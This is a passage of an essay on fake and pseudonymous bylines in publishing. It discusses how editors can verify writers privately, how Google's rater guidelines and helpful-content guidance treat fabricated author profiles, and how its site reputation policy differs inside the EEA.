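Weak checks also hurt newcomers. In WUWM's *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, The Local's editor called the aftermath of the open call that brought in Goldiee's pitch "a bit disastrous". He received far more pitches than ever before, and most were clearly AI-generated. If editors respond by ending open calls, unknown writers lose one of their few ways to get published. A predictable check after a pitch is accepted is fairer than silently ignoring every writer the editor doesn't know.

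Someone reporting on their own government or a criminal gang may need a pseudonym to stay safe, and a passport scan in a publisher's files could reveal their identity to a hacker or a court. Schellmann and colleagues describe a similar problem with cameras that record where a picture came from. Authoritarian governments could use the data to track reporters, so some newsrooms send photographers into hostile places without such cameras. Their pictures then look less trustworthy than authenticated ones.

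An editor can verify a person privately and still print a pseudonym. In September 2018 The New York Times published an anonymous opinion article by a Trump administration official whose identity its opinion editors knew. The writer, Miles Taylor, revealed himself more than two years later. A smaller publication could have one editor look at an identity document on a call, keep no copy, and record only who checked it and when. It would then state in a note to readers that the name is a pseudonym and that the editor knows the writer's identity.

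Pen names can protect writers' privacy from readers without hiding the writers from the publisher. Even if AdVon used them for privacy, as it claimed, an honest arrangement would have let someone at Sports Illustrated confirm who the reviewers were.

Private verification still requires the writer to trust the editor, and some people in danger will reasonably refuse. A press freedom organisation or a journalist known to both sides could vouch for them instead. The check also doesn't reveal hidden interests, such as a real crypto writer with an agreed pseudonym owning the token they recommend, so the editor should ask about payments and holdings.

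### Google's rules on false authors

Since companies often want press coverage for the sake of their search rankings, Google's treatment of authors could affect whether inventing them pays.

Google has human quality raters judge samples of search results against a set of guidelines. In January 2025 it expanded their section on deception. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Updated Raters Guidelines Target Fake EEAT Content*, the new examples include AI-generated text with made-up author profiles meant to suggest that people wrote it, and authors who falsely claim credentials. "E-E-A-T" stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, which Google wants raters to look for.

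The wording that Waugh quoted in June 2025 was already in the January version, months before Press Gazette's reports on fake experts. He presented the change as a crackdown that Google had announced in May, after those reports.

Google says it uses raters' scores to evaluate its ranking systems and that the scores "don't directly influence ranking", so a rater can't demote a site by giving it a bad score. If raters consistently gave low scores to pages that a proposed change had promoted, Google's engineers could reject the change. But the engineers would still need to find something a computer can measure that distinguishes invented authors from real ones.

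Emma-Elizabeth Byrne of Gentoo Media gave a talk at a search-marketing conference on how to create false author profiles, titled "Fake EEAT Till You Make EEAT". She told Waugh that the crackdown proved such profiles affect rankings, and that the best ones are almost undetectable. The crackdown doesn't prove that they affect rankings, because Google can ask raters to notice something that its software doesn't measure. But if enough site owners believe they do, the rule against fake profiles could encourage people to create more of them.

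Google's advice to site owners took longer to change. In guidance on AI-generated content, Google (2023) told creators to aim for original, high-quality work however they produced it, and to think about who made it, how and why. *Google Updates Guidelines to Punish Sites That Use Fake Bylines* (Christian, 2026) quotes a separate help page on creating helpful, reliable content, where Google said sites that clearly identified their creators were probably "on a path to success". A site could follow that advice by inventing a creator.

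At the start of October 2026, Google added a warning to the same help page. The warning describes fabricated creator profiles as "a form of deception" and a sign of a low-quality page, and gives AI-generated headshots, made-up names and false credentials as examples (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Warns Against Deceptive Authorship Information*). Schwartz recalls that Google had once told him it wasn't worried about faked author information. The raters' guidelines already described this kind of deception, so the main change was that Google now told site owners directly (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance*).

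Google's examples in the warning concern profiles that make content look as if human experts wrote it. A profile that claims a false career at NASA clearly breaks this rule. A real security expert who openly uses a pseudonym doesn't obviously break it, and neither does a real journalist with an AI headshot. The warning is therefore narrower than some summaries suggest, including Schwartz's, which reduces it to instructions such as not using AI-generated headshots and not making up author names.

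Around the same time, Google told sites to check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing it, according to *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026). A site could follow this advice and still publish the content under an invented name.

### Whether Google can find them

Harrison Dupré and Christian found that Brown Brothers Media's sites often appeared at the very top of Google News's personalised "For You" page, even though Google had described the sites' methods to its raters some 20 months earlier. When Futurism asked about the sites, Google gave a generic comment and took no lasting action that the reporters could see. After Futurism published its story, Google moved to suppress the sites in Search and Google News, according to Christian. Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing soon afterwards.

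This suggests that Google can have a powerful effect when it acts, since the company depended heavily on Google for readers. It doesn't show that Google's systems can detect invented authors. Futurism had already found them, and the sites had other faults, including plagiarism, that could have justified the suppression. Google also suppressed the sites before it added the new warning, so the warning can't be the reason.

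Google says its "automated quality systems" treat fabricated profiles as untrustworthy, but it has not published how often they detect one or wrongly flag a real author. Google can compare a biography with other pages, but a biography copied across several pages, like Williamson's, would match whether or not it was true. Publishers, unlike Google, can check their payment records or ask the writer to join a call.

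### Outside content on trusted sites

Google's site reputation policy, introduced in 2024, covers a related practice, in which a trusted site publishes outside content just to exploit the site's good position in search results. An example is a page of casino recommendations on a newspaper's website. The policy applies based on why the content was published, regardless of who wrote it, so an ordinary opinion article by an invented columnist might not break it.

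On 28 August 2026, after discussions with the European Commission, Google announced that its site reputation policy would work differently for people searching inside and outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that a manual action, a penalty imposed after review, still affects the offending section's results for people outside the EEA. For people inside the EEA, the penalty doesn't apply, but Google may separate the section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks on its own merits. Site owners can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible owners can then take a dispute to mediation.

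A penalised section could therefore rank lower in search results for a reader in London than for one in Dublin. The European treatment might eventually have a similar effect on a section full of hidden promotion, because the section would lose the benefit of the site's reputation. Readers would not learn from either treatment who wrote or paid for the articles.
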